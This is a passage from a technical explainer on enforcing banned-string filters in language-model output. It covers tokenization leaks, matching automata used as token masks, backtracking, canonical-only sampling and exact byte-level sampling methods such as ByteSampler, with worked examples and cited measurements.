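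A banned word that gets past the filter once may also keep getting past it for the rest of the text. Chatzi and colleagues had one of OpenAI's GPT-4o models translate longer texts into German, and looked at words that it first wrote in non-canonical tokens and then used again. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence had the same non-canonical tokens. In 10%, every later occurrence had the canonical tokens, and the remaining 2% had a mix of the two.

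None of these papers reports a leak rate with a ban switched on, so the percentages in the last table are calculated, not measured. An operator could measure the rate with the sampler that Chirkova and colleagues devised. They would choose contexts in which the model is likely to write the banned word, apply the ban's mask at each step, and restrict the sampler to tokens that spell the word, recording the total probability of those tokens before each choice. They would then multiply the totals within each sample. The average of these products estimates the leak at that point, counting only tokenizations that start and end with the word. A short word doesn't need sampling, because the operator can add up the probabilities of all its tokenizations directly (a five-letter word has at most 16).

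## Checking the text while still sampling tokens

A filter can ban byte strings while the model still samples tokens. Before each draw, the software works out which tokens would complete a banned string, given the text so far, and masks them. This method is the strongest rival to exact byte-level sampling because it runs the model only once per token and doesn't need to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities.

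### The matching automaton

The text so far may be thousands of bytes long, but only the end of it matters. If the only banned string is "bad", the software needs to know whether the text ends in "ba", in "b" or in neither. A matching automaton keeps track of this. It is a small state machine with one state for each beginning of a banned string, and each new byte determines the next state:

| Text ends in | Next byte "b" | Next byte "a" | Next byte "d" | Any other byte |
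|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither (start) | "b" | start | start | start |
| "b" | "b" | "ba" | start | start |
| "ba" | "b" | start | match | start |

After "ba", another "b" doesn't send the automaton back to the start, because that "b" could be the first letter of a new "bad".

Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published the standard method for longer lists in 1975. It arranges the banned strings in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. It then adds failure links, which the automaton follows when no branch fits the next byte. *RACER* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, describes the automaton in the state "she" when the next letter is "r". This could happen in a filter if the ban list contained "shell" and "her" and the model were writing "usher". No banned string begins with "sher", so the automaton follows the failure link from "she" to "he",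 takes the "r" branch there, and reports a match with "her". Without the link, it would return to the start and miss the match.

Once the automaton is complete, the software can replace the failure links with direct transitions. Each byte then needs only one lookup, however many strings are on the list. The operator can ignore capitalization by sending "B" and "b" along the same transition.

### From states to token masks

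To test a token, the software runs all of its bytes through the automaton from the current state. If the automaton reaches a match at any of them, the software masks the token. For "bad", the masks are:

| Text ends in | Masked tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| neither | any token that contains "bad" | "bad", " bad", "badly" |
| "b" | the same, and any token that begins with "ad" | "ad", "ads" |
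| "ba" | the same as in the first row, and any token that begins with "d" | "d", "do" |

In the earlier worked example, a ban on the token "bad" left three other ways to write the word, with a total leak of about 0.00082. The automaton also masks "bad" at the start of the word, and the sampler again divides the remaining probabilities by 0.98, so "bat" rises from 0.002 to 0.00204. But the automaton then masks "d" after "ba", "ad" after "b", and "d" after "b" + "a" as well, which reduces the leak to zero.

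The automaton leaves the tokens "ba" and "b" available for other words, which a ban on those tokens would not, but it makes some of those words slightly more likely than they should be.

### Why no segmentation gets through

The proof rests on the fact that the automaton reads bytes and never sees where one token ends and the next begins. After the token "ba" it is in the same state as after "b" + "a". Suppose, then, that an output did contain a banned string:

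1. Take the byte that completed the first banned string in the output. It belonged to some token.
2. Just before the sampler drew that token, the automaton was in the state for all the bytes written up to then.
3. Running the token's bytes from that state leads to a match, because one of them completes a banned string.
4. The software had therefore masked the token, and the sampler could not have drawn it.

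So no such output exists. Because the argument doesn't depend on merges, pretokenization or the model's training, it holds for tokenizers that don't use BPE and for the fine-tuned OLMo model that wrote up to 92% of its tokens non-canonically. It also covers leading spaces, longer tokens that contain the string, and tokens that straddle the string's edge.

The mask removes a token only if that token would complete a banned string, so the model can still write any other text, in every tokenization that was possible before.

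*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives a more general version of this result. It combines an automaton that reads characters with a machine that turns tokens into characters, and every token sequence that the combination accepts decodes to permitted text. For a pattern that allows "foo" any number of times followed by "d", the combined automaton accepts "foo" as one token or as "f" + "oo", and also accepts the token "food", which spans two parts of the pattern. If the vocabulary is too small, some permitted text may have no token sequence that produces it. For example, a model whose only tokens are the digits 0 to 9 can't write hexadecimal numbers that contain letters. A vocabulary that includes all 256 single bytes, such as GPT-2's, doesn't have this problem.

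The guarantee depends on the software having accurate information about the text. If the interface changes the output after the check, for example by deleting invisible characters, it can join two harmless pieces into a banned string.

### Setting it up

The operator has to decide which state the automaton is in when sampling begins. If the ban covers the whole document and the prompt ends in "ba", the software should run the end of the prompt through the automaton before sampling, so that "d" is masked in the first draw. In a chat, where the reply appears as a separate message, the automaton should normally begin in its start state.

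Special tokens mark events such as the end of a message. If the interface removes such a token from the output and joins the text on either side, "b" + marker + "ad" reaches the reader as "bad". The automaton should therefore stay in its current state when it reads a token that will be removed this way, as if the token had no bytes.

An automaton that reads bytes needs no special treatment for a character split between two tokens, provided the software gives it each token's raw bytes. A check on decoded characters has to buffer the first bytes until the rest arrive, or it could lose the character and let a banned string through.

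The operator can calculate the masks in advance, since testing every token in the vocabulary before every draw would be slow. The software puts the vocabulary into a separate trie and walks it once for each state of the automaton. Tokens that begin with the same bytes share that part of the walk, and when the automaton reaches a match, the software can mask the entire branch below.

A mask of one bit per token takes about 6.3 kilobytes for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A list of 1,000 strings of ten bytes each needs at most about 10,000 states, so all the masks together take about 63 megabytes. Most of this data is repeated, because a token that contains a banned string is masked in every state. The software can store the repeated part once and record only the additional masked tokens for each state, such as those that begin with "d" after "ba".

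*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports timings for a related task, restricting the output to a fixed list of permitted strings. It builds an Aho–Corasick automaton from the vocabulary and runs it over a trie of the permitted strings. For Qwen3-8B, this took 30 to 40 milliseconds for lists of 10 to 10,000 strings, and 67 milliseconds for 100,000. A ban list reverses the roles of the two structures, so its timings could differ, but precomputing the masks is unlikely to be an obstacle.

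The sampler should apply the mask before it discards unlikely tokens. If it first keeps only the five most likely tokens, for example, the mask may remove all five and leave no token to sample.

### Dead ends

A ban on plain strings rarely leaves the model with no permitted token. Each banned string can rule out only one next byte, its last, so if the vocabulary has a token for every byte, a list of fewer than 256 strings always leaves at least one token permitted. The more common problem is that all the permitted tokens are poor continuations.

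Like a ban on a sequence of tokens, the mask acts only when the model is about to complete the banned text. If the operator bans "Hypnopaturist", the model can write "Hypnopaturis" before the mask removes the "t", and then has to add some other letter or stop. This may be good enough for an offensive word but not for a password, because the reader now has all but the last character. The operator could ban a shorter beginning of the password, but this would also block any other text that begins the same way.

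Rules about whole words make such dead ends more likely. Suppose the operator wants to ban "bad" but allow "badge" and "badly". The filter can't confirm a match until a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text follows the word. The model may therefore write "bad", but the software then masks every token that doesn't continue the word, including the token that ends the text. If the model would otherwise have written "a bad idea", it now has to turn "bad" into a longer word, whether or not one fits.

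### What existing libraries do

Programmers can use existing libraries for constrained decoding, which apply rules about text to a model that samples tokens, usually to force the output into a data format such as JSON. After each token, the library updates a checker, computes a mask of the tokens that the rule allows next, and lets the sampler draw from them.

Checking is difficult because tokens don't line up with the parts of a rule. In JSON, a quotation mark closes a piece of text and a comma separates it from the next item, but many vocabularies combine the two in a single token. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) call these bridge tokens in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, solve school maths problems and answer in JSON. Without constraints, it got 41.5% right. Accuracy fell to 30.8% when the checker considered only one part of the grammar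 at a time, and so missed the bridge tokens, but was 41.8% when all of them were included.

Their system, DOMINO, does most of its computation before generation. It follows every token in the vocabulary from every state of a character-level automaton and records which parts of the grammar the token covers. It stores the results in one tree per state, and during generation a parser removes the branches that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. The preparation took one to five seconds for most of the grammars they tested and about 20 seconds for the programming language C.

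Other libraries divide the work between preparation and generation differently. Outlines precomputes which tokens a regular expression (a compact pattern for text) permits in each state. XGrammar sorts tokens in advance into those whose validity depends only on the current position in the grammar and those whose validity also depends on what is still open, such as an unclosed bracket. It checks only the second group during generation. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) presents a checker that makes a similar division and has computer-checked proofs of correctness. llguidance precomputes little and walks through a trie of the vocabulary at each step.

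A ban on fixed strings is easier to enforce than any of these grammars because it doesn't require tracking brackets. The operator can remove the match states from the automaton that finds the banned strings and use the rest as the permitted pattern. Every finite list of banned strings also has a regular expression that matches any text without them, but it soon becomes too unwieldy to write by hand.

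Bridge tokens matter even more for banning strings than for enforcing a format. A format checker forbids any bridge token it misses, which makes the output worse. A ban permits tokens by default, so if it misses one that straddles the edge of a banned string, the string gets into the output.

Since a ban seldom applies, the software can also avoid computing a mask at most steps. DOMINO's opportunistic masking option tests the token the sampler drew and computes the rest of the mask only if that token fails. On free-form JSON this slowed generation by about 4%. Chatzi and colleagues describe a version for random sampling. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then takes the token with the highest result that passes the test. This gives exactly the same probabilities as applying the full mask.

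A correct library still enforces only the rule that its user wrote. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, used regular expressions to control how open models write requests to web services. In one test, the constraints reduced the average share of requests with addresses or methods that the service didn't define from 31% to zero. But they found that some of the models' output got through small gaps in the expressions, such as in how they handled a quotation mark inside quoted text. They wrote 125 test cases of code that the rules had to accept or reject. The operator of a ban list could test it the same way, using variants of the banned strings and innocent words that resemble them.

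### Holding back and backtracking

Instead of preventing a match, the software can let it happen and then undo it:

1. The model generates freely, and the software runs each new token through the matching automaton.
2. If there is a match, the software deletes the output back to the token in which the banned string began.
3. It blocks that token at that position only, and the model continues from there.

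The Antislop sampler from Paech and colleagues works on this principle.

Backtracking avoids many of the dead ends that a mask creates. When the model completes "Hypnopaturist", the software removes the entire word, and the model can generate a different word instead of just a different last letter. Backtracking also makes rules about whole words easier to enforce, since the software can wait for the space after "bad" and then go back to the beginning of the word.

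Blocking the first token doesn't prevent the model from spelling the same word with other tokens. If the software blocks "bad", the model may write "ba" + "d" at the same position. The automaton finds that too, and the software then blocks "ba", which also rules out, at this position only, harmless words that begin with that token. The number of attempts is limited because a word of n bytes has at most n tokens that are prefixes of it, plus any longer tokens that start with the whole word or have a space in front.

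Many services display a reply as the model writes it, so the software has to hold back any text it might still need to delete. The automaton's state shows how much to hold back. In the start state, no banned string is partly matched, so the software can release everything. In the state "ba", it has to hold back those two bytes, and it should also hold back the rest of their token because it can only rewind to a token boundary. If " ba" is one token and the software has already released the space, the replacement would also have to begin with a space. For plain strings, the delay is never much longer than the longest banned string.

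This method delays the output, and the model has to replace the discarded tokens. Backtracking adds little work for words that rarely come up, but much more in a text that keeps returning to a banned subject.

### Masks and backtracking in a game of Taboo

Candussio and colleagues compared a static filter with a backtracking filter in their experiment with 194 Italian Taboo cards. The static filter, described earlier, masked the same tokens throughout a description. The backtracking filter checked each word only after the model had finished it, comparing the word's stem with the stems of the forbidden words. If it found a match, it returned to the word's first token and blocked that token at that position.

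They tested Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the latter with and without a stage of written reasoning before its answer. Each description could have up to 30 words. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained a forbidden word or a related form:

| Method | Gemma | gpt-oss, no reasoning | gpt-oss, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 64.4 | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.2 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
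| Static token ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backtracking | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The static ban never failed because it also masks the beginnings of each stem. Backtracking failed in about four descriptions, all by gpt-oss. Candussio and colleagues don't explain these failures, and their appendix mentions zero violations, which is true only of Gemma. One possible cause is that a check that runs only when a word ends can miss the last word of a text if nothing follows it. A filter of this kind should run once more when the model stops.

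Although the static ban masked many more tokens than backtracking, it did surprisingly little damage here. Candussio and colleagues had a second copy of Gemma guess the target word from Gemma's descriptions. The word was among its ten most likely answers for 17.5% of cards with the static ban and 17.0% with backtracking. With gpt-oss as the guesser, the figures were 7.7% and 8.8%. But these texts were very short, and Paech and colleagues found severe damage when they banned tokens in longer fiction.

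Both filters made gpt-oss more likely to use the target word, which a player must not say but which was on neither list. Without reasoning, the model used it in 12.9% of descriptions when nothing was banned and in 17.5% under either filter. With reasoning, the figure rose from 4.1% to 7.7% under the static ban and 12.4% with backtracking. When a filter blocks the obvious words, the model becomes more likely to use others, so an operator should check whether any of those belong on the list too.

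### Writing only canonical tokens

Another approach is to keep the token-level ban and remove the alternative segmentations. Vieira et al. and Chatzi et al. built samplers that mask every token that would make the output non-canonical. In the worked example, "ba" + "d", "b" + "ad" and "b" + "a" + "d" are all non-canonical, so a canonical-only sampler with a ban on the token "bad" has no leak at that point.

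In the German tests by Chatzi and colleagues, the restriction added at most 0.003 seconds per token to a normal time of about 0.02 seconds, and it lowered quality scores by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It is cheap because the sampler needs to check only the newest pair of tokens. Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024), in *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA*, had earlier shown how to build an automaton that recognizes canonical sequences. The pair test does the same job more simply, and Hayase and colleagues give a short proof that it works:

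1. Put two canonical sequences side by side and tokenize the joined text. If no merge crosses the boundary between them, the tokenizer treats the two sides separately and returns the same tokens, so the joined sequence is canonical.
2. If a merge does cross the boundary, the tokenizer's output has a token that spans it, because BPE never undoes a merge. The sequence with a break at that point is therefore non-canonical.
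3. BPE only merges neighbouring symbols. The first merge to cross a boundary joins a piece of the token on the left to a piece of the token on the right, so the tokens further away make no difference.

In "Th" + "ing", for example, the merge that makes "hing" crosses the boundary between the two tokens, so the pair is non-canonical unless pretokenization prevents that merge.

As with GPT-2's line breaks, pretokenization can make the test reject canonical text, and a sampler that relies on the test can't write that text. In OLMo2's tokenizer, two spaces on their own form a single token, so two single-space tokens are non-canonical. But when the digit "0" follows, the tokenizer splits the spaces before it applies any merges, so the canonical form is two single-space tokens and then "0". A sampler that tests the text after each token rejects the second single-space token before it reaches the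 digit. If it uses the double-space token instead, it has to reject the "0", so it can't write two spaces followed by a zero.

This also limits Chatzi and colleagues' theorem that adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence can never make it canonical. They prove it for BPE, Unigram and WordPiece, but with pretokenization it needs extra conditions, which OLMo2's tokenizer evidently doesn't meet. Vieira and colleagues work around such cases with a list of exceptions, which occasionally lets a non-canonical pair through. Hayase and colleagues keep both ways of splitting the text as candidates until the following bytes determine which is canonical.

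Even a perfect canonical-only sampler doesn't make a token-level ban secure, because the canonical tokens of a string depend on the text around it. A tiny vocabulary from *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) is enough to show this. It has four tokens: "a", "b", "aa" and "ab". Suppose that the tokenizer first merges a + a and then a + b, and that the operator bans the string "ab" by banning its token:

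| Text | Canonical tokens | Does the ban stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| ab | "ab" | yes |
| aab | "aa" + "b" | no |
| aaab | "aa" + "ab" | yes |
| aaaab | "aa" + "aa" + "b" | no |

All four texts contain "ab", and each has only one canonical tokenization. That tokenization may or may not include the banned token, depending on whether the number of a's is odd or even. To close the gap, the operator would also have to ban "aa" followed by "b", and in a real vocabulary every banned string has its own such cases.

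Software could find them all. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* shows how to convert a pattern over characters into an automaton over tokens, in one version that accepts every segmentation and another that accepts only the tokenizer's own. A ban built on the first version holds without canonical-only sampling. An operator could also get a ban that holds by combining the second version with canonical-only sampling, but it would depend on an exact model of the tokenizer's merges and exceptions.

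## How exact byte-level sampling works

The filters in the last section all left the model generating text one token at a time. Exact byte-level sampling instead picks one of the 256 possible bytes, adds it to the text and repeats. The model still produces probabilities for tokens, so the software has to calculate each byte's probability from them. Researchers developed the methods for doing this to fix a fault in how models continue a prompt, rather than for filtering.

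### The prompt boundary problem

Encoding a prompt forces a token boundary at its end, even if the prompt stops partway through a word, where the tokenizer would not have put one. In the earlier example from OLMo2-1B, "ld" after "Hello" + " wor" was about 60 times less likely than " world" directly after "Hello", so typing more of the word made the rest of it less likely. The model's most likely continuation of "Hello wor" was "l" and then a comma.

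Hayase and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem. It comes from training on canonical tokens. In the training text, "world" after a space is always the single token " world", so the token " wor" is good evidence that the next letters are not "ld".

Even a perfectly trained model would have the problem. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) show this in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, using a language of two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer merges two neighbouring A's whenever it can, so the token "A" never has another A after it. A model that learns this correctly will never continue the prompt "A" with a second A, however common "AA" is in the language.

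A single space at the end of a prompt can change a model's output. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model wrote about "ills of the world" instead.

English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a whole word and no space. This doesn't work in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, or in program code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, counted how often a word ends inside a token under seven tokenizers. This happened to 14% to 25% of words in Chinese and 3% to 38% in German, which has long compounds. In code, more than half of all punctuation marks ended inside a longer token under every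 tokenizer except Gemma's. The researchers then asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the answer, cut off at one of these places. Accuracy fell by 60% to 95% compared with a cut at a token boundary, and larger models did no better.

A common fix, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed text. This solves the trailing-space problem, but removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Hello, worl" as "Hello" + "," + " wor" + "l". When token healing removes the "l", the most likely token that begins with "l" is "l" again, and the model then writes "Hello, worlwide".

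A byte-level sampler has the same problem after most bytes, because the text then ends inside a word. It can't just encode the text so far and add up the next-token probabilities by first letter. When Hayase and colleagues tried this with OLMo2-1B on English text, the loss was 6.94 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the same model predicting whole tokens.

### Adding up the sequences that cover a prefix

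Exact byte-level sampling accounts for every token sequence that the model could be in the middle of writing. A token sequence covers the text so far, a byte string s, if its decoded text begins with s and its last token is the first to reach or pass the end of s. For example, "Hello" + "," + " world" and "Hello" + "," + " worldwide" both cover "Hello, worl".

The probability that a text begins with s is then the sum over its covering:

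P(text begins with s) = Σ P(T), over all T that cover s

The probability that the next byte is b follows by division:

P(b | s) = P(text begins with s followed by b) / P(text begins with s)

Infinitely many texts begin with s, but the sum needs only finitely many terms. Once a token sequence covers s, every continuation also begins with s, and the probabilities of those continuations add up to one, so each sequence in the sum can end at the token that reaches the end of s.

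This method depends on each new token adding at least one byte and leaving the earlier bytes unchanged. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) extends it to conversions that break this rule, such as replacing the word "bad" with "ungood". To find the probability that the converted text begins with "ba", the software has to count originals that begin with "ba" but not "bad". It has to count the complete text "ba" separately, because that text qualifies but some of its continuations don't. The paper also covers conversion to lower case, where the probability of "ab" is the sum of the probabilities of "ab", "Ab", "aB" and "AB". The number of originals doubles with every letter, so the paper uses approximations for harder conversions.

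Coverings are large even for plain bytes. The covering of "Hello, worl" under GPT-2 contains 36,608 token sequences, but a few of them hold nearly all of the probability. Vieira and colleagues found 98.2% on the sequence that ends in " world" and 0.7% on the one that ends in " worldwide". The most likely sequence that stops exactly where the prompt does has about 0.002%. Ordinary encoding produces a sequence of this kind, which is why the model continues the prompt so badly.

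### Beam summing

The covering can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so software can't add up the probabilities of all its sequences. Vieira and colleagues' method, beam summing, keeps only the most likely part. At each byte of the text, it extends the sequences it has kept, removes those that don't match, and keeps the K most likely groups. A group contains all sequences that share the same finished tokens and differ only in the last, unfinished one. The method doesn't use the tokenizer's merge list, so a non-canonical sequence stays in the sum if the model gives it a high enough probability.

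With Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probabilities hardly improved beyond K = 8. The method processed about 27 bytes per second at K = 8 and three at K = 128.

The software can discard a sequence it later needs. When Hayase and colleagues tested beam summing on 10,000 pieces of text with a 1B Llama 3 model, K = 1 failed on 25.6% of them because no remaining sequence could produce the next byte. Larger values of K reduced the failure rate to about 1.4%.

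### Keeping only canonical sequences

Phan and colleagues instead reduce the covering by assuming that the model gives non-canonical sequences no probability, which leaves far fewer sequences to add up. Their Byte-Token Representation Lemma states that the sum over canonical covering sequences then gives the exact probability of the prefix s. This holds because every text has one canonical tokenization, and if the text begins with s, that tokenization begins with exactly one member of the canonical covering. The sum therefore counts each text that begins with s exactly once.

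The lemma also makes the sequences easy to find. The software chooses a place where the last token might start and runs the tokenizer on the text before it, which gives that text's only canonical tokenization. It then adds each token that begins with the rest of s and checks that the result is canonical. It repeats this for every possible starting place, working backwards from the end.

In an invented example from the same paper, the prefix is "yummy" and its canonical tokens are "yum" + "my". The backward search finds "yum" + "my", "yum" + "myu", and "yum" + "m" + "yum", the beginning of "yummyum". Token healing removes "my" and can find the first two but not the third, because that would require choosing "m" first, which is shorter than "my".

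The software has to do the full search only once. For each later byte, it keeps the sequences that agree with the new byte and adds those in which a new token starts at that byte.

### The Valid Covering Tree for "hypot"

Hayase and colleagues, whose method ByteSampler appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, arrange the canonical covering as a tree. They illustrate it with the prefix "hypot", which could begin "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse". A tiny invented vocabulary with all the single letters and four longer tokens is enough to show how it works. The tokenizer learned the longer tokens in the order "th", "ot", "hy", "hyp".

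1. Start with the tree of all possible token sequences. Each path from the root is one sequence, so the tree is infinite.
2. Remove every branch that conflicts with "hypot", and end each path at the token that reaches the final "t". There are three ways to write "hyp" ("hyp", "hy" + "p" and "h" + "y" + "p") and three ways to cover "ot" ("ot", "o" + "t" and "o" + "th"). That leaves nine sequences, which are the full covering.
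3. Remove every path with a non-canonical pair of neighbouring tokens, using the pair test from the last section. "h" + "y", "hy" + "p" and "o" + "t" all fail. Only "hyp" + "ot" and "hyp" + "o" + "th" remain.
4. Group what remains by the next byte after "hypot", and add up the probabilities in each group.

Both remaining sequences are canonical, but for different texts. In "hypothesis", the tokenizer merges "t" and "h" first, so the "o" stays on its own. In "hypotenuse", no "h" follows the "t", so the tokenizer merges "o" and "t" into "ot".

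For the last step, suppose the model gives "ot" a probability of 0.1 and "o" a probability of 0.5 after "hyp". After "hyp" + "o", it gives "th" a probability of 0.8. The sequence "hyp" + "ot" ends exactly where the prefix ends, so the software also needs the probabilities of the next token. Suppose these are 0.9 for "e" and 0.1 for all other tokens combined.

| Sequence | Next byte | Probability after "hyp" |
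|---|---|---|
| "hyp" + "o" + "th" | h | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| "hyp" + "ot", then "e" | e | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| "hyp" + "ot", then another token | other | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.50 |

Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 80% for "h", 18% for "e" and 2% for other bytes. Ordinary sampling would have encoded the prompt as "hyp" + "ot" and given "e" a probability of 90%. It would almost never have produced "hypothesis", because "ot" + "h" is non-canonical.

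If the sampler now draws "h", the software removes the branch with "ot" and extends the other. Only one path is left, so the tokens on it are settled. ByteSampler moves settled tokens out of the tree and continues from there, instead of building a new tree for every byte.

### Why the tree stays small

In the example, one more byte decided between "ot" and "o" + "th". Martin Berglund and Brink van der Merwe proved in 2023 that BPE tokenizers need only a limited number of further bytes to settle a token. The limit depends on the tokenizer, not on the length of the text. Tokens that end further back than this limit are the same in every sequence in the tree, so they form a single trunk that branches only near the end.

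The branching part is also small. Let L be its length in bytes. The last token can start at no more than L + 1 places, and the text before each place has only one canonical tokenization. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the branching part therefore has at most (L + 1) × V edges.

The tree can still have many branches. If the text ends in a space, the last token could be almost any of the tens of thousands that begin with a space. A single model run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the software doesn't need a separate run for each. The running time depends on the number of positions from which the model has to predict, and on average the tree has only 0.72 more of these than plain encoding. ByteSampler scores all the branches in one batch and deletes stored data for branches that no longer match the text.

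Pretokenization sometimes adds branches, because ByteSampler has to keep two possible ways of splitting a text until later bytes rule one out. For example, many tokenizers split off the ending "'ve" but not "'v", so a text that ends in "'v" could still be split either way.

### What "exact" means

ByteSampler and the method of Phan and colleagues reproduce the model's probabilities for text exactly, except that they drop the probability the model puts on non-canonical sequences. According to the measurements in an earlier section, this probability is usually small per token but not zero.

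The invented numbers for "bad" show the effect. Suppose the text so far is "ba" and the sampler needs the probability that "d" comes next. To keep the table short, assume that no tokens other than those listed earlier can continue the word in a way that matters:

| Sequence | Full covering | Canonical only |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| "bat" | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| "ba" + "d" | 0.0004 | dropped |
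| "ba" + another token | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| "b" + "ad" | 0.0002 | dropped |
| "b" + "a" + "d" | 0.0002 | dropped |
| "b" + "a" + another token | 0.0008 | dropped |
| Total | 0.0272 | 0.0256 |
| Share in which "d" comes next | 76.5% | 78.1% |

The full sum gives the probability that the token-based model really implies, 76.5%. The canonical sum is off by less than two percentage points.

For some strings the difference is much greater. With Gemma, a sampler that dropped non-canonical sequences would lose almost all of the probability of "Hypnopaturist". Such a sampler would also badly misrepresent a model trained on randomly split text.

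Unusual formatting also matters. On part of the Wikipedia dataset, where hyphens appear as "@-@", Vieira and colleagues measured a loss of 0.76 bits per byte when they scored only the canonical tokens with Llama 3.2 1B. Beam summing, which can include noncanonical tokens, reduced the loss to 0.64. By contrast, on ordinary English from OLMo2's training corpus, ByteSampler's loss was 0.87 bits per character, close to the original model's 0.85.

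When ByteSampler generates every byte of the output, it drops non-canonical token sequences at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The resulting probabilities match those of a token sampler that masks non-canonical tokens at each step, like the canonical-only samplers in the last section. They differ slightly from the probabilities that would result from sampling complete texts without masking and then discarding the non-canonical ones. Hayase and colleagues know of no efficient way to sample from that second distribution.

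The methods also differ in small ways. Phan and colleagues don't require the last pair of tokens in a covering sequence to be canonical, so their method has more sequences to score. Hayase and colleagues doubt that such differences matter much in practice and compare the methods by how much compute they need.

### The cost

Hayase and colleagues took 10,000 random pieces of English text, each 100 characters long, and estimated how many tokens the model would have to process to handle each one correctly:

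| Method | Tokens per piece of text |
|---|---|
| Plain BPE, no correction | 23.51 |
| ByteSampler | 24.24 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing earlier results | 25.61 |
| Phan and colleagues, without reuse | 72.99 |
| Full covering | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

Correcting the end of a prompt therefore adds almost no time. The software can build the tree once, pick one of its sequences at random according to their probabilities, and let the model continue in ordinary tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B and a 512-byte reply, this took 2.84 seconds, compared with 2.85 for normal sampling.

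Drawing every byte separately took 13.7 seconds, or 4.8 times as long. The prompt in this test had 636 bytes in 127 tokens, about five bytes per token, so the slowdown is roughly what one would expect from running the model once per byte instead of once per token. Better handling of the tree would save very little of that extra time. A ban that must act on each byte as the sampler draws it incurs the full slowdown for the whole reply.

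ByteSampler was still the fastest of the byte-level methods in most tests. It produced 37 bytes per second with OLMo 2 7B, while the method of Phan and colleagues produced 14 with Llama 2 7B, a model of similar size. Phan and colleagues also report that their program uses a lot of memory. Beam summing with K = 1 was slightly faster than ByteSampler at writing 500 bytes without a prompt, but much slower with a long prompt, taking 25.4 seconds to ByteSampler's 2.95 for a prompt of 1,000 bytes and a reply of 100.

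### Special tokens and unsupported tokenizers

A sampler that could draw only bytes would never finish, because the token that ends a message has no bytes. ByteSampler therefore adds special tokens as choices alongside the 256 bytes. It takes their probabilities from the branch of the tree that ends exactly where the text ends, since the model can't end a message halfway through a token. In the "hypot" example, that branch is "hyp" + "ot". When a special token occurs in the prompt, ByteSampler closes the tree at that point and starts a new one.

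Many of the 256 bytes have zero probability at any given step, either because they would make invalid UTF-8 or because no token sequence in the tree leads to them. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method built on ByteSampler, has to account for these zeros.

Whether an operator can use an exact method depends on the model's tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues sort the common ones into two families, according to the software library whose format they follow, and list some models that fit neither:

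| Tokenizer | Examples | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face byte-level BPE | gpt-oss, Llama 3 and 4, Qwen 1 to 3, DeepSeek V3, OLMo 2 | ByteSampler |
| SentencePiece BPE | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Yi | Phan and colleagues |
| Neither | Gemma 1 to 3, Kimi K2, Nemotron 3 and 4 | none of the above |

The method of Phan and colleagues doesn't work for the first row because it assumes that the beginning of a canonical sequence is always canonical. Pretokenization breaks this assumption, as with OLMo2's two spaces before a zero. The list dates from May 2026, so the operator of a newer model has to check the model's tokenizer. ByteSampler also doesn't work with Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers, because the pair test fails for them. Beam summing has fewer tokenizer requirements, but its results are approximate. It also takes a lot of computation for models that spread their probability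 over many tokenizations, such as those trained on randomly split text.

All of these methods need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step. Anyone running an open model has these probabilities. Commercial APIs usually return them for only the few most likely tokens, if at all, so their customers can't convert the model to byte-level sampling.

### Temperature and top-p on bytes or tokens

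Most services adjust the model's probabilities before sampling. They often set a temperature, which makes likely choices more likely when it is below 1. Many also use top-p, which keeps only the most likely choices up to a chosen total probability. These settings give different results when applied to bytes than when applied to tokens.

Suppose the next token is "cat" with probability 0.4, "dog" with probability 0.3 or "dot" with probability 0.3. A sampler that always takes the most likely token picks "cat", but one that always takes the most likely byte starts with "d", because "dog" and "dot" have a combined probability of 0.6. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The chance that the first letter is "d" is then 53% if the temperature is applied to tokens and 69% if it is applied to bytes.

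ByteSampler can apply sampling settings to either token probabilities or byte probabilities. To reproduce a service's existing settings, it changes the token probabilities in the tree before adding them up into byte probabilities. If it applies the settings to the byte probabilities instead, the output no longer follows the distribution that token sampling would give.

This doesn't necessarily make the output worse. Hayase and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model complete program code from a random point. With a temperature of 0.7, its first attempt passed the tests 81.0% of the time when the setting was applied to bytes and 79.0% when it was applied to tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the figures were 80.0% and 78.7%. An operator who wants to know how a ban affects the output should apply these settings to bytes in both versions or to tokens in both, or the comparison will mix two changes.

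### Models retrained to write bytes

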